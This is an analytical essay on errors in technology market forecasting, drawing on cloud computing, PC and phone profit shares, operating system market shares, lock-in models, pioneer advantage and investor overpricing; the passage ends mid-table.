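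Online advertising seems to fit the law best. MediaPost reports that in December 2000 the industry's trade association and a research firm raised their forecast of growth from 50 percent to 70 percent. Spending then fell from $8.2 billion in 2000 to $7.2 billion in 2001. In 2002 the bank JPMorgan forecast $8.8 billion for 2006, and the research firm eMarketer at one point forecast $9.3 billion. eMarketer later estimated that actual spending in 2006 was $16 billion.

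JPMorgan was looking four years ahead, about as far as Forrester had looked when it overestimated online retail, so the forecast horizon does not explain this reversal. But Forrester was forecasting during a boom and JPMorgan after a crash, and both seem to have assumed that the current mood would last.

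## Errors about which layer earns the money

In April 2011 Forrester forecast that customers worldwide would spend $241 billion on cloud computing in 2020. In November 2020, Gartner (2020) put that year's spending at $257.5 billion, only 7 percent more. Forrester's total looks excellent for a forecast made nine years ahead, but the forecast gave investors little reason to bet on Amazon's cloud business, because it expected the market for standard rented computing power to peak in 2014 and then shrink.

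### The cloud in 2020, as forecast in 2011

Forrester's $241 billion covered three kinds of cloud, according to Datamation. Public clouds, which many customers share, made up $159.3 billion. Virtual private clouds, in which a provider walls off part of its equipment for one customer, made up $66.4 billion. Private clouds, which companies run for themselves, made up the remaining $15.9 billion. Gartner counts only public clouds, so the 7 percent gap is between figures for two different markets. Gartner (2021) also raised its total for 2020 by 22 percent nine months later, to $313.9 billion.

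Cloud spending splits into layers. Infrastructure services rent out servers and storage, and platform services provide tools for building and running software on them. Application services are finished programs used online, and business process services handle a whole task, such as payroll. The table compares Forrester's public cloud forecast with Gartner's revised count and IDC's *Worldwide Public Cloud Services Market Totaled $312 Billion in 2020*, in billions of dollars. Most of the forecasts by layer come from Software Strategies Blog's *Sizing the Public Cloud Computing Market* (2011). That article gives $4.7 billion for infrastructure, but TahawulTech gives $4.8 billion, which makes the layers add up to Forrester's total.

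| Layer | Forecast | Gartner's count | Log error | IDC's count | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 132.6 | 120.7 | −0.09 | 148.4 | +0.11 |
| Platforms | 11.9 | 58.9 | +1.60 | 47.6 | +1.39 |
| Business processes | 10.0 | 46.1 | +1.53 | Not counted | – |
| Infrastructure | 4.8 | 64.3 | +2.59 | 67.2 | +2.64 |
| Other | None | 23.9 | Undefined | 49.2 | Undefined |
| Total | 159.3 | 313.9 | +0.68 | 312.4 | +0.74 |

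"Other" means management, security and desktop services in Gartner's count and system software in IDC's. IDC has no category for business processes, so the total error for IDC is calculated without them in the forecast too.

Forrester was within about 12 percent on applications by either count. Infrastructure earned more than 13 times the forecast. By itself, that error would have raised the total by only 37 percent, because Forrester had given infrastructure 3 percent of the market:

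actual total ÷ forecast total = sum of (layer's forecast share × layer's actual ÷ forecast)

Errors in different layers can also cancel. If application spending had been $60 billion below the forecast, that shortfall would have cancelled out the infrastructure error.

The 13-fold figure is unfair to Forrester, though. In Forrester's *Sizing The Cloud* (2011), the firm predicted that infrastructure customers would move from public clouds to virtual private ones. It expected them to spend $21.04 billion there in 2020, according to Schireson Associates' *Virtual Private Cloud* (2012), a study for the network equipment maker Cisco. Schireson Associates define a virtual private cloud as a partition of a larger cloud, which may be a public one. Amazon and its rivals now sell such partitions as an ordinary part of their public clouds, so Gartner's count almost certainly includes them. The fairer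 comparison therefore adds Forrester's virtual private forecast to its public one:

infrastructure: ln(64.3/25.8) = +0.91

everything else: ln(249.6/199.9) = +0.22

total: ln(313.9/225.7) = +0.33

Forrester expected infrastructure to get 11.4 percent of this wider market, and it got 20.5 percent. The log error of 0.91 in its infrastructure forecast is the sum of 0.33 for the size of the market and 0.58 for infrastructure's share. Including clouds on equipment dedicated to one customer would hardly change this, since IDC put spending on them at only $5 billion in 2021.

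### Two revisions

Forrester raised its forecast for 2020 twice. Data Center Knowledge reports the 2014 version, and Forrester's *Public Cloud Market Will Grow To $236 Billion In 2020* gives the 2016 version. Both forecasts combine infrastructure with platforms, so the table also combines them for 2011. The log errors use Gartner's revised count.

| Forecast made | Total | Log error | Applications | Log error | Infrastructure and platforms | Log error |
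|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 159.3 | +0.68 | 132.6 | −0.09 | 16.7 | +2.00 |
| 2014 | 191 | +0.50 | 133 | −0.10 | 44 | +1.03 |
| 2016 | 236 | +0.29 | 155 | −0.25 | 64 | +0.65 |

Forrester analyst Andrew Bartels told Computerworld in 2014 that the cloud was turning "from a complement to a replacement for existing technology." Part of the change that year may just reflect a difference in which services were counted. Adding virtual private infrastructure to the 2011 forecast gives $37.8 billion for infrastructure and platforms, not far below $44 billion.

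Forrester's forecast of the total improved with each revision, but its 2016 forecast for infrastructure and platforms in 2020 was still only about half of what they earned. Its forecast for applications became less accurate by Gartner's count, although it was within 5 percent by IDC's. Forrester's own later figures also show an underestimate. *Predictions 2021 Cloud Computing Powers Pandemic Recovery* has public cloud infrastructure growing 35 percent to $120 billion in 2021, which implies about $89 billion in 2020, 39 percent above the 2016 forecast if both cover the same services.

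Forrester later became much more optimistic. Its *Public Cloud Is Poised To Surpass $1 Trillion By 2026* (2022) puts cloud infrastructure services at nearly $496 billion in 2026. Even that forecast looks low, because by Synergy's count, which may cover slightly different services, customers spent a third of that amount in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Falling prices and growing use

Forrester expected adoption of rented infrastructure to stay high, but thought that falling prices would shrink the market. It cited Moore's law, the tendency of chips to hold about twice as many transistors every two years. The missing piece is how much more people buy when the price drops, since

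revenue = price × quantity

Suppose prices halve every three years, falling to an eighth of their starting level after nine. Forrester forecast that public infrastructure revenue would grow from $2.9 billion in 2011 to $4.8 billion in 2020, which would mean about 13 times as much use. Actual revenue was $64.3 billion, which would mean about 180 times as much. Forrester could have been right about prices and still have greatly underestimated revenue.

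Cheaper mobile phone minutes had already led people to talk so much more that they spent more in total. TahawulTech also quotes Forrester's prediction that most online software companies would rent their infrastructure from other providers. Forrester expected spending on online software to grow sixfold, so this prediction should have made it more cautious about forecasting a decline.

Forrester also predicted pressure on profit margins. Despite cheap computing power, Amazon kept 35 percent of its cloud revenue as operating profit in 2025. Renting out a server is easy to imitate, but few companies can pay for data centers on Amazon's scale, and moving a company's software from one cloud to another is expensive.

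### Who profited from a notebook computer

IBM's decision to buy the PC's processor and operating system from other companies took years after the 1981 launch to have its full effect. Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, in *Who profits from innovation in global value chains*, say that Intel and Microsoft had taken control of the PC's main technical standards by the late 1980s. Once almost every computer ran the same software on compatible processors, buyers could switch brands without losing anything, and computer makers had to compete mainly on price. Thompson, in *Value Chains*, adds that because the computer makers dealt with the customers, they also had to pay for supporting Microsoft's software.

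Dedrick and colleagues measured the result using teardown reports, in which engineers take a product apart and estimate what each component cost. One product was a 2005 HP notebook that sold for $1,399. They allowed 15 percent for the retailer and distributor, which left HP with $1,189. Parts and assembly cost $856, so HP's gross profit was $333 before overheads such as research and marketing.

Intel's and Microsoft's parts made up about 30 percent of HP's price, or roughly $357. At the two companies' average gross margin of 66 percent, they earned a combined gross profit of about $240. HP's gross profit was larger, which is a little surprising given the usual account.

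The companies rank differently by operating margin than by gross margin. The table gives both for 2005. Gross margin is gross profit as a percentage of sales, and operating margin also subtracts overheads.

| Company | Part in the notebook | Gross margin (%) | Operating margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Operating system | 84.8 | 36.6 |
| Intel | Processor and related chips | 59.4 | 31.1 |
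| Fujitsu | Hard drive | 26.5 | 3.8 |
| HP | Brand and final seller | 23.4 | 4.0 |
| HP's contract manufacturers | Assembly | 6.1 | 2.4 |

At an operating margin of 4 percent, HP would have made about $48 on the notebook. Intel and Microsoft, at 31 to 37 percent of $357, would have made $110 to $130. These figures are rough because the margins cover everything each company sold, including HP's printers, but the differences are too large for this to reverse the result. Dedrick and colleagues also found that Intel and Microsoft were the only two firms in the notebook with operating margins above the electronics industry's normal range of −2 to 25 percent.

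No computer maker had 20 percent of the world market by then, while Microsoft had over 90 percent of its layer and Intel 80 percent. IBM was losing money on PCs when it sold the business to Lenovo. IBM's planners had badly underestimated PC sales in 1981, but a perfect sales forecast would only have given them reason to build more computers, not to insist on an exclusive license from Microsoft.

### Operators, phone makers and platforms

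A mobile phone brings in money from its sale and from the monthly service contract. *The distribution of value in the mobile phone supply chain* (Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, 2011) breaks down both sources of income for Motorola's RAZR, a popular 2004 phone that the operator Cingular (now AT&T) sold in the US. Motorola received about $350 per phone, $250 from the customer and $100 from Cingular as a subsidy. The phone cost $144 to make, so Motorola's gross profit was $206. Cingular took in $1,155 from the average customer over two years and made a gross profit of about $804, or $704 after the subsidy. All the component suppliers together made about $47 per phone.

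They made similar estimates for two other phones.

| Phone | Phone maker's gross profit | Operator's gross profit | Operator ÷ maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola RAZR, Cingular | $206 | $704 | 3.4 |
| Palm Treo 650, Sprint | $228 | $975 | 4.3 |
| First iPhone, AT&T | $284 | $1,248 | 4.4 |

The iPhone at first increased AT&T's gross profit per customer, and AT&T made more than four times as much as Apple on each iPhone customer. The common account, that the iPhone took the profits away from the operators, does not describe this early period. The iPhone figures assume a $200 subsidy, and AT&T had disclosed that iPhone users paid it 1.6 times as much as its other subscribers.

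Operators have to pay for their networks out of this money. Dedrick and colleagues find that Motorola earns more than Cingular on the RAZR when they compare operating profit instead. Cingular's operating margin in 2005 was 5 percent, against Motorola's 13 percent. But Verizon's wireless business had an operating margin of 23 percent, higher than that of any phone maker in the study.

Return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of everything a company owns, separates the two layers more clearly. It was 1 percent at Cingular and 3 percent at Sprint, but 13 percent at Motorola and 16 percent at Nokia. (The study has no figure for Verizon's wireless business.)

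The iPhone changed who had bargaining power. Apple reportedly got AT&T to give it a share of subscribers' monthly payments, and AT&T said that about 40 percent of its iPhone users had come from other operators. Apple also sold apps through its own store, which made it costly for customers to switch to another kind of phone. *Capturing Value in Global Networks* (Kraemer, Linden and Dedrick, 2011) finds that Apple kept the largest share of the value in the iPhone's supply chain. *Intangible assets and value capture in global value chains* (Dedrick and Kraemer, 2017) attributes Apple's success to its own intellectual property, its use of its suppliers' inventions, and a strategy of selling a few models at high prices.

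European operators bought their expensive 3G licenses expecting to profit from mobile shopping and entertainment. Customers did eventually buy these services, but often from companies that had paid nothing for the network. By 2011 the operators were lobbying for Apple and Google to share its cost. The per-phone estimates stop in 2008 and leave out app sales, so they do not measure how much profit later moved to the platforms.

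### Teece's argument as a forecasting method

The economist David Teece proposed a general explanation for results like these in a 1986 paper. As Dedrick and colleagues describe it, the profits from an innovation depend on how easily rivals can copy it, who controls the complements customers need to use it, and whether the industry has settled on a dominant design, after which firms compete on price. If the innovation is easy to copy, the innovator should control the complements that are hard to get elsewhere, or someone else will collect the profits.

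This fits the PC well. Other companies could copy IBM's design but not Windows or Intel's processors. It also fits Apple's iPod music player. Apple wrote the software, ran the music store and controlled the accessory connector. In 2005 Apple and HP spent nearly the same share of their sales on research, but Apple's operating margin was 11.8 percent and HP's was 4.0 percent.

Teece made at least one prediction that can be checked. He argued that American companies could not design products and leave the manufacturing to firms abroad, because "profits will accrue primarily to the low cost manufacturers." In 2005 the company that assembled the iPod had an operating margin of 3.1 percent. Manufacturing had become a service that Apple could buy from several firms, so the prediction was wrong, though his general argument may be right.

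The argument would also have been hard to apply to the PC in 1981. An analyst looking for a hard-to-copy complement might well have chosen IBM's brand and sales force, since Microsoft had only just bought its operating system, and cheaply. The operating system became hard to replace only after many people had bought programs that ran on it. Someone applying the argument to the cloud in 2011 could have reasoned, much as Forrester did, that rented servers are easy to imitate and that software companies would therefore earn the profits.

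Teece's argument works better for firms whose position is clear. PortalPlayer, which made the iPod's main chip, had the highest operating margin in the supply chain in 2005, at 20.4 percent. But 93 percent of its sales went to Apple's assemblers, and Apple could replace it within about 18 months. An analyst could have predicted trouble from those facts alone. Apple began designing iPods without PortalPlayer's chips in 2006, and another chip company bought the firm. Qualcomm, which owned the technology behind one of the main mobile standards, had an operating margin of 36 percent, while Freescale, which made similar chips for a standard that many firms supplied, had a margin of 10 percent.

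Dedrick and colleagues call the theories they use "prescriptive rather than predictive" and say they are not testing them. To test Teece's argument fairly, analysts would have to apply it to many young markets, record which layer it favors in each, and check the profits ten years later. In markets with five layers, they would have to be right clearly more than a fifth of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing. The PC, the iPod and the cloud cannot be used for this test because everyone already knows how they turned out.

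### The value that customers keep

Customers gain too when they buy something for less than it is worth to them. Of the $299 price of Apple's iPod, $45 went to the retailer, $30 to the distributor, $144 to parts and assembly, and $80 to Apple. A buyer who would have paid $400 also gained $101, which does not appear in any company's accounts.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated what share of the gains from better technology goes to producers. The title refers to Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that innovators earn high profits until competitors catch up. Nordhaus based his estimate on the relationship between productivity, prices and profits in US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He concluded that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations. Buyers got nearly all the rest, mostly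 through lower prices.

The estimate depends on two numbers. Nordhaus found that innovators initially keep about 7 percent of the gain, and he judged that this share fades by about 20 percent a year. A simplified calculation shows how the two combine. An innovation that saves $1 a year forever is worth 1/r today, where r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money loses value compared with money now. If the innovator's part starts at a and fades at rate λ, it is worth a/(r + λ), and so

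innovator's share = a × r ÷ (r + λ)

With a = 7 percent and λ = 20 percent, this gives 2.2 percent at a discount rate of r = 9 percent and 1.4 percent at r = 5 percent. The exact figure is uncertain, but the share stays small for any reasonable discount rate.

Taken literally, 2.2 percent means that an innovation is worth about 45 times the extra profit the innovator makes from it. That multiple doesn't apply to revenue, because most revenue pays for costs and ordinary returns to investors. The 2.2 percent is an average across thousands of firms, many of them in industries where copying is easy, and Microsoft probably kept a much larger share. If a firm made $10 billion of extra profit, the total value of its innovation would be about $455 billion at a capture rate of 2.2 percent but $50 billion at 20 percent.

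For the same reason, a market's revenue is a poor guide to how useful the technology is. If Forrester had been right that infrastructure spending would shrink while adoption stayed high, providers would have had a disappointing market even as their customers got more computing power every year for less money.

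## Errors about which firm wins

In 1991 Gartner forecast which operating systems PC customers would choose. Operating systems became one of the two most profitable layers of the PC industry. Microsoft's MS-DOS had taken 90 percent of the market in 1989, but it was aging. Its possible successors included Microsoft's own Windows and IBM's OS/2. Tech Monitor gives Gartner's figures for each system's share of new installations.

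| Operating system | 1990 share (%) | Forecast for 1995 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 12 | 41 |
| OS/2 | 1 | 21 |
| Macintosh | 10 | 20 |
| Unix | 3 | 6 |
| All others | 5 | 2 |
| Remainder, presumably MS-DOS without Windows | 69 | 10 |

Gartner also predicted that no operating system would ever again take 90 percent of the market. By March 1997, the research firm Dataquest put Microsoft's share at around 90 percent, counting three versions of Windows together, and OS/2's at 2 percent, according to Twentyman in the magazine *Computer Business Review*.

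Gartner picked the right leader and correctly predicted that IBM would fail to move most users to OS/2, but OS/2 got only a tenth of the share Gartner predicted. Gartner expected Microsoft to have about 51 percent of the market, counting leftover MS-DOS sales with Windows, so it assigned 39 points to the wrong companies. Dataquest's figure is from a year or two after 1995, the year Gartner's forecast covered, but that difference cannot explain so large an error. Gartner's 2011 smartphone forecast misallocated 33 points.

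The main mistake was about concentration, which has a simple measure. Square each percentage share, add up the squares and divide 10,000 by the total. The result is the number of equal-sized competitors that would make the market equally concentrated. With Microsoft's 51 percent counted as one competitor, Gartner's forecast gives

10,000 ÷ (51² + 21² + 20² + 6² + 2²) ≈ 2.9

and the outcome gives about 1.2. Gartner expected a market with the equivalent of nearly three equal competitors and got one with hardly more than one.

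*Is OS/2 losing?* (Bechtold, 1991) reports that Jonathan Yarmis, a Gartner vice president, called OS/2 technically better but said that "users buy applications, not operating systems." If that is true, the system with the most users attracts the most programs, which bring it more users. Gartner used this argument to predict which system would lead, but it should also have used it to ask how far ahead that system would get. Gartner also forecast that by 1995 a company would spend $3,870 a year to run a Macintosh, $4,962 to run an OS/2 machine and $5,167 to run a Windows machine. If those forecasts were right, buyers mostly chose the system that was most expensive to run.

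A forecast of no change would have been more accurate. If the remainder of the 1990 market was all MS-DOS, Microsoft had 81 percent, only 9 points below the outcome. But the same rule would have failed badly for smartphones, where it would have left Symbian as the leader in 2015.

### Merrill Lynch's cloud companies

Merrill Lynch named companies without estimating their market shares. Its 2008 note listed ten "core plays" in cloud computing, and Hamilton reports that Merrill Lynch thought Google and Salesforce, a seller of online sales software, were in a position to benefit. The following year it published a "Cloud Dozen," which The BLN lists as Akamai, Amazon, Cisco, EMC, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Rackspace, Salesforce, Symantec and VMware.

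Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all on the list, together now receive 61 percent of spending on cloud infrastructure. Salesforce became one of the largest sellers of online software. The other eight companies on the list gained less from the cloud. IBM and Rackspace rented out computing power but never came close to the top three. Intuit moved its accounting and tax programs online. The remaining five mostly sold equipment, software or network services that clouds and their customers use. Dell later bought EMC, and Broadcom bought VMware.

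So four of the twelve became large cloud suppliers. Merrill Lynch did better with a shorter list of the six companies it considered "most leveraged" to the cloud, meaning most exposed to it: Salesforce, Microsoft, Intuit, Rackspace, Google and Amazon. Four of those six became large suppliers. If the bank had drawn six names at random from 30 plausible companies, the chance of catching all of today's top three would have been

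(6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 0.5%

Comparing Merrill Lynch's list with a random draw somewhat overstates the bank's skill, because these companies were already rich. An investor also needed to know which of the six would lead, and the bank did not rank them. In March 2009 Griffin and Tseng listed "buy" ratings for the shares of Google, Microsoft and Salesforce but "neutral" for Amazon, which became the largest supplier. Those ratings were about each company's share price over the next year, so they are only weak evidence of what the bank thought about the cloud.

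Merrill Lynch was also right that older software companies would enter the market by buying others. Oracle later bought three of the firms that Griffin and Tseng named as key players (Sun, NetSuite and Taleo), and SAP bought a fourth, Concur.

Other analysts at the time were doubtful about Amazon. Maguire (2009), in *Five Companies Shaping Cloud Computing*, asked several of them who would win. David Smith of Gartner said there was no leader yet, although he called Amazon an early leader in its segment. Andi Mann of Enterprise Research Associates said that basic infrastructure providers were "a dime a dozen" and earned low margins. Jeffery Lindsay of Bernstein Research expected companies with their own business services to dominate and leaned towards Salesforce, as did Rebecca Wettemann of Nucleus Research.

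Lindsay guessed that Amazon's cloud revenue was under $10 million a year. Amazon claimed 440,000 registered customers, so his guess implied less than $23 a year per customer. Many registered customers may have bought nothing, but the figure still looks low. The doubts about Amazon came mostly from a belief that its layer, rented servers, would be a poor business, as Forrester predicted in 2011. Anyone who believed this was bound to underrate the company that rented out the most servers. Errors about layers and errors about firms are therefore often the same mistake, and an analyst who treats them as independent will underestimate how wrong a forecast can be.

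### Why the winner is hard to name

One explanation is that chance decides which firm wins, and that small early advantages grow. A simple model uses an urn of colored balls, and Hand, in *History Matters*, shows how to run it on a spreadsheet. Two systems, A and B, start with one user each, and each new user joins a system with probability equal to its current share. The first newcomer therefore joins A with probability 1/2. If that happens, A has two of the three users, and the next newcomer joins it with probability 2/3. If that newcomer also joins A, the probability rises to 3/4, and so on.

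The chance that the first three newcomers all join A is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

There are three ways for exactly two of them to join A, and each has a probability of 1/12, so that also comes to 1/4. In fact every result is equally likely:

| Newcomers who join A | Urn | If everyone tossed a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0 | 25% | 12.5% |

This stays true however many people join. Once there are 100 users, A is equally likely to have any number from 1 to 99, and there is a 40 percent chance that one of the two systems has at least 80. If each user chose by coin toss, a split that uneven would almost never happen.

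Market shares settle because each new user changes them less as the total grows. Suppose A has 60 percent of the users at some point. The table gives the typical distance (one standard deviation) between that share and A's eventual share.

| Users when A has 60 percent | Typical later change in A's share |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points |
| 100 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points |

A forecaster who waits can be quite accurate, but one who forecasts at the start can fully understand the process and still be unable to predict which firm will lead.

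A head start improves a technology's chances of winning but does not guarantee it. Hand starts the light-water nuclear reactor with four balls and two other reactor types with one each, because the US Navy had already studied light water for its submarines. In ten runs of 30 draws, light water came first nine times, with shares from 47 to 81 percent, and last once, with 28 percent. Its actual share was about 70 percent after 31 years. Hand chose the size of the head start arbitrarily, so the simulation illustrates the idea but does not test it.

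This urn can end up with any split of shares, but many markets end up more lopsided than this urn tends to. In Hand's second version, newcomers favor the leader more strongly. A system with two-thirds of the users attracts the next newcomer with a probability of 84 percent instead of 67, and the urn soon fills up with one color.

The economist W. Brian Arthur reached the same kind of outcome without an urn. Four journals turned down the work over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. The first version is *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), and the published one is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). In the model, half of the customers naturally prefer system A and the other half prefer system B. They arrive in random order, choose once and never switch. Each system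 becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

Suppose each extra user makes a system worth $10 more to everyone, and A's natural customers value it $95 above B when the two have equal numbers of users. They will choose B once it is ten users ahead, because that lead is worth $100. If B's natural customers are equally attached to B, everyone chooses the system they naturally prefer until one leads by ten. Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails, and it takes 100 customers on average to reach ten in either direction. After that, everybody chooses the leader, and its market share approaches 100 percent.

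If A's natural customers are more loyal and hold out until B is 20 ahead, the odds become

chance that A wins = 20 ÷ (20 + 10) = 2/3

Arthur argues that someone who knew all the preferences exactly, but not the order of arrival, could not do better than this probability. Their forecast of A's average share would be 67 percent, which would be wrong every time because A ends up with nearly everything or nearly nothing. A forecast that spreads the market over several competitors may therefore be an average of very different outcomes. Gartner's 41 percent for Windows could have been defended as such an average if Gartner had not also ruled out any company reaching a 90 percent share.

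Arthur does not claim that all markets work like this. Where adoption makes a technology more expensive, as when the good dam sites for hydroelectric power run out, competitors share the market predictably. They can also share it if further adoption stops bringing benefits before one of them is far enough ahead. The model leaves out strategy, because it assumes that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. Microsoft owned MS-DOS and set its price, and it was not simply lucky when it kept the right to license the software to IBM's competitors. The model also assumes that customers never switch, but phone owners replace their phones every few years, and Symbian lost its large early lead within five years.

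### Whether being first helps

If early users matter so much, the first firm to sell a product, the pioneer, should have a good chance of leading the market later. Older studies found that it did. In PIMS, a large database of businesses, pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, and 70 percent of market leaders were pioneers.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argue that these figures are too high. The database contained only surviving businesses, and companies classified themselves, which led 52 percent to claim to be pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used published records from the time to identify who sold first, covering about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. If half of all pioneers are gone, counting them would by itself cut the average market share from the survivors' 29 percent to about 15 percent.

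The firms that did well over the long run led the market early in its growth, but they entered on average 13 years after the pioneer. The gap was shorter for mainframe computers. Remington-Rand sold the first one in 1951, and IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

This fits Arthur's model better than it first appears to, because the model rewards the lead in users, and the first firm to sell may still have few users when large numbers of customers arrive. The 13-year average is also a serious problem for forecasters, because the eventual leader may not be selling the product, or even exist, when they make the forecast. CoreWeave, the specialist AI cloud, started about a decade after Amazon's cloud, so no forecast made in 2009 could have named it.

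*First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) disputes some of Golder and Tellis's classifications. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copiers, but Lieberman and Montgomery think it pioneered a separate market, plain-paper copiers. The finding therefore depends partly on market boundaries, which the researcher has to draw with hindsight. Lieberman and Montgomery still accept that pioneers have no automatic advantage. They cite a study in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that.

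They argue that an early lead lasts only if something protects it:

- technology that rivals cannot copy
- scarce resources that the first firm can buy up
- a high cost to customers of switching
- network effects, meaning that a product becomes more useful as more people use it

Earlier research found that imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost, and that they copied 60 percent of such innovations within four years.

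The evidence that network effects protect pioneers is mixed. *First in, First out?* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004) studied 45 office products and household goods and found that network effects on the whole shortened the pioneer's survival, possibly because buyers wait to see which standard will win. For radical or technology-intensive products, though, pioneers survived longer when network effects were stronger. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers have lower shares and fail more often when later entrants get much better technology. Operating systems had strong network effects and cloud computing had high switching costs, so a good forecaster would at least have expected an early leader in either market to be hard to dislodge.

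### Pricing every firm to win

Investors forecast winners too, since a company's stock price depends on how much they expect it to earn. Cornell and Damodaran (2020) argue in *The Big Market Delusion* that investors in large new markets price each firm as though it will get a large market share, and that these shares add up to more than the whole market. They attribute this to overconfidence, because founders tend to believe their product is better than the competition and venture capitalists tend to believe they can pick winners. The investors in one firm may have sensible views about the market as a whole, but they do not leave enough room for the other firms.

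Online advertising is the case with the most complete numbers, which Damodaran first worked out in a blog post, *Big Markets, Over Confidence and the Macro Delusion!* (2015). In August 2015, investors valued Facebook's business at $245.7 billion, and its revenue over the previous year was $14.6 billion. Damodaran assumed that investors wanted a return of 9 percent a year and that Facebook would keep its operating margin of 32.42 percent. He then raised the growth rate until his estimate of the business's value matched its price. This required revenue to grow about 24 percent a year, to $129.3 billion in 2025.

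A rough check is possible without his full model. If Facebook paid nothing out for ten years, investors wanting 9 percent would need it to be worth

$245.7 billion × 1.09¹⁰ ≈ $582 billion

in 2025. Its operating profit that year would be 32.42 percent of $129.3 billion, or $41.9 billion. The price therefore made sense if investors in 2025 would pay about 14 times operating profit, which is not an outlandish multiple.

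Advertising brought in 91 percent of Facebook's revenue. Damodaran assumed that proportion would hold, so Facebook needed $117.7 billion of advertising revenue in 2025. He repeated the calculation for the other listed companies that sold online advertising, and the total was $523 billion.

Advertisers worldwide had spent $545 billion in 2014, of which $138 billion went online. In Damodaran's optimistic case half of all advertising would be online by 2025. His total matches growth in advertising of 5 percent a year:

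$545 billion × 1.05¹¹ × 50% ≈ $466 billion

| | Advertising revenue implied for 2025 ($ billion) | Share of a $466 billion market |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 117.7 | 25% |
| All other companies on the list | 405.3 | 87% |
| Total | 523.0 | 112% |

Market shares cannot add up to 112 percent, so Damodaran concluded that investors were overpricing the companies as a group. He noted that the true excess was probably larger, because the list left out private companies such as Snapchat and because he had assumed high profit margins, which reduce the revenue a company needs to justify its price.

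The market grew much bigger than Damodaran's optimistic case. Facebook, now Meta, passed $117.7 billion of advertising revenue in 2023, two years early. In 2024 Meta and Alphabet together reported about $425 billion, nearly as much as that case allowed for the whole world in 2025. The $523 billion therefore no longer looks excessive. Damodaran's reasoning was sound, but he compared share prices with a forecast of market size that was too low.

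Damodaran (2019) repeated the calculation in *The Market is Huge!*, a summary of his work with Cornell, and got $573 billion for 2029. He saw the small increase over four years as a sign that investors were becoming more realistic. The same summary describes two groups of companies whose prices did collapse. By the end of 1999, venture capitalists were putting 39 percent of their money into internet companies. More than two-thirds of the online retailers that were publicly traded in March 2000 later failed, and Amazon lost 90 percent of its value before recovering.

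The other group was the ten most valuable listed cannabis companies in October 2018, which investors priced at over $48 billion together, more than 20 times their revenue. Cannabis shares lost more than half their value within about a year, but adding up the revenue implied by the companies' prices would probably not have given a warning. With a 9 percent return, a price of 14 times operating profit and a 20 percent margin, $48 billion implies about $29 billion of revenue in 2024. Cautious forecasters expected a $70 billion market that year, so the ten companies needed about 40 percent of it, which was optimistic but arithmetically possible.

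### When high prices for many firms make sense

There is a good reply to anyone who looks at a dozen expensive companies with little revenue and concludes that investors have gone mad. Suppose that one of ten firms will take nearly all of a market and be worth $100 billion, that the others will be worth nothing, and that nobody can tell which is which. A fair price for each is then

10% × $100 billion = $10 billion

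If ten firms are each valued at $10 billion, and one ends up worth $100 billion while the other nine fail, people will later mock the investors who bought the nine. But somebody who bought all ten would break even. Arthur's model describes a market where this would be the right way to price firms.

Now suppose that each firm's investors are overconfident and put its chance of winning at 25 percent. They pay $25 billion for each firm, or $250 billion for all ten. Nine still fail and one still wins, so neither the failures nor the winner's success shows whether investors were overconfident. Damodaran wrote in his slides for the 2015 post *The Macro Delusion* that one, two or even three advertising companies were probably undervalued while the group was overvalued.

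The two examples differ in the sum of the firms' implied chances of winning, which is 100 percent in the first and 250 percent in the second. A firm's implied chance is its price divided by what it would be worth if it won, assuming that prices already allow for the time investors must wait. If only one firm can win, the sum should not exceed 100 percent, and it should be somewhat lower because the winner may be a firm that nobody can buy yet. Golder and Tellis's 13-year gap suggests that this is a substantial possibility.

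The winner-take-all argument also requires a reason to expect a single winner, such as the network effects or high switching costs found in operating systems. It is hard to see what would have given one cannabis grower most of the world market. Without such barriers, new entrants keep arriving and push down margins, and there is no $100 billion prize.

Price changes over time are another clue. If investors believe that only one firm can win, good news about one firm should lower its rivals' share prices, and the arrival of a strong new competitor should lower the prices of existing firms. If every firm's price rises on news about a single company, investors may be overlooking competition, or they may have learned that the whole market will be larger, so this evidence is only suggestive.

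The total is the best of these tests, but it is no more accurate than the estimate of market size behind it. Damodaran found that the total exceeded the estimated market ten years ahead by 12 percent, but Gartner's forecast of smartphone sales was 22 percent too low after only four years. An excess as small as Damodaran's could easily come from a low estimate of the market or from the choice of discount rate. In the simplified calculation, investors who accepted 8 percent a year instead of 9 would have needed only about $477 billion of revenue. The total would have to be two or three times the market, as in the invented case of the overconfident investors, to make a convincing case for collective overpricing.

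## Which of the three errors is largest

Sixteen forecasts for these markets gave a date and a figure that can be checked against later counts. The share error in the table is the number of percentage points misallocated. Most forecasters gave no shares. Dates that fall between two counts are estimated by assuming steady percentage growth.

| Forecast | Horizon (years) | Log error of size | Years early or late | Share error (points) |
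|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mobile phones, about 1980 for 2000 | 20 | +4.80 | 12 early | – |
| World mobile phones, Motorola 1991–92 for 2000 | 8 | +1.79 | 4.4 early | – |
| US mobile phones, 1993 for 1997 | 4 | +0.79 | 2.6 early | – |
| World mobile phones, ITU 1995 for 2000 | 5 | +0.84 | 2.1 early | – |
| US mobile phones, EMCI 1995 for 2000 | 5 | +0.31 | 1.3 early | – |
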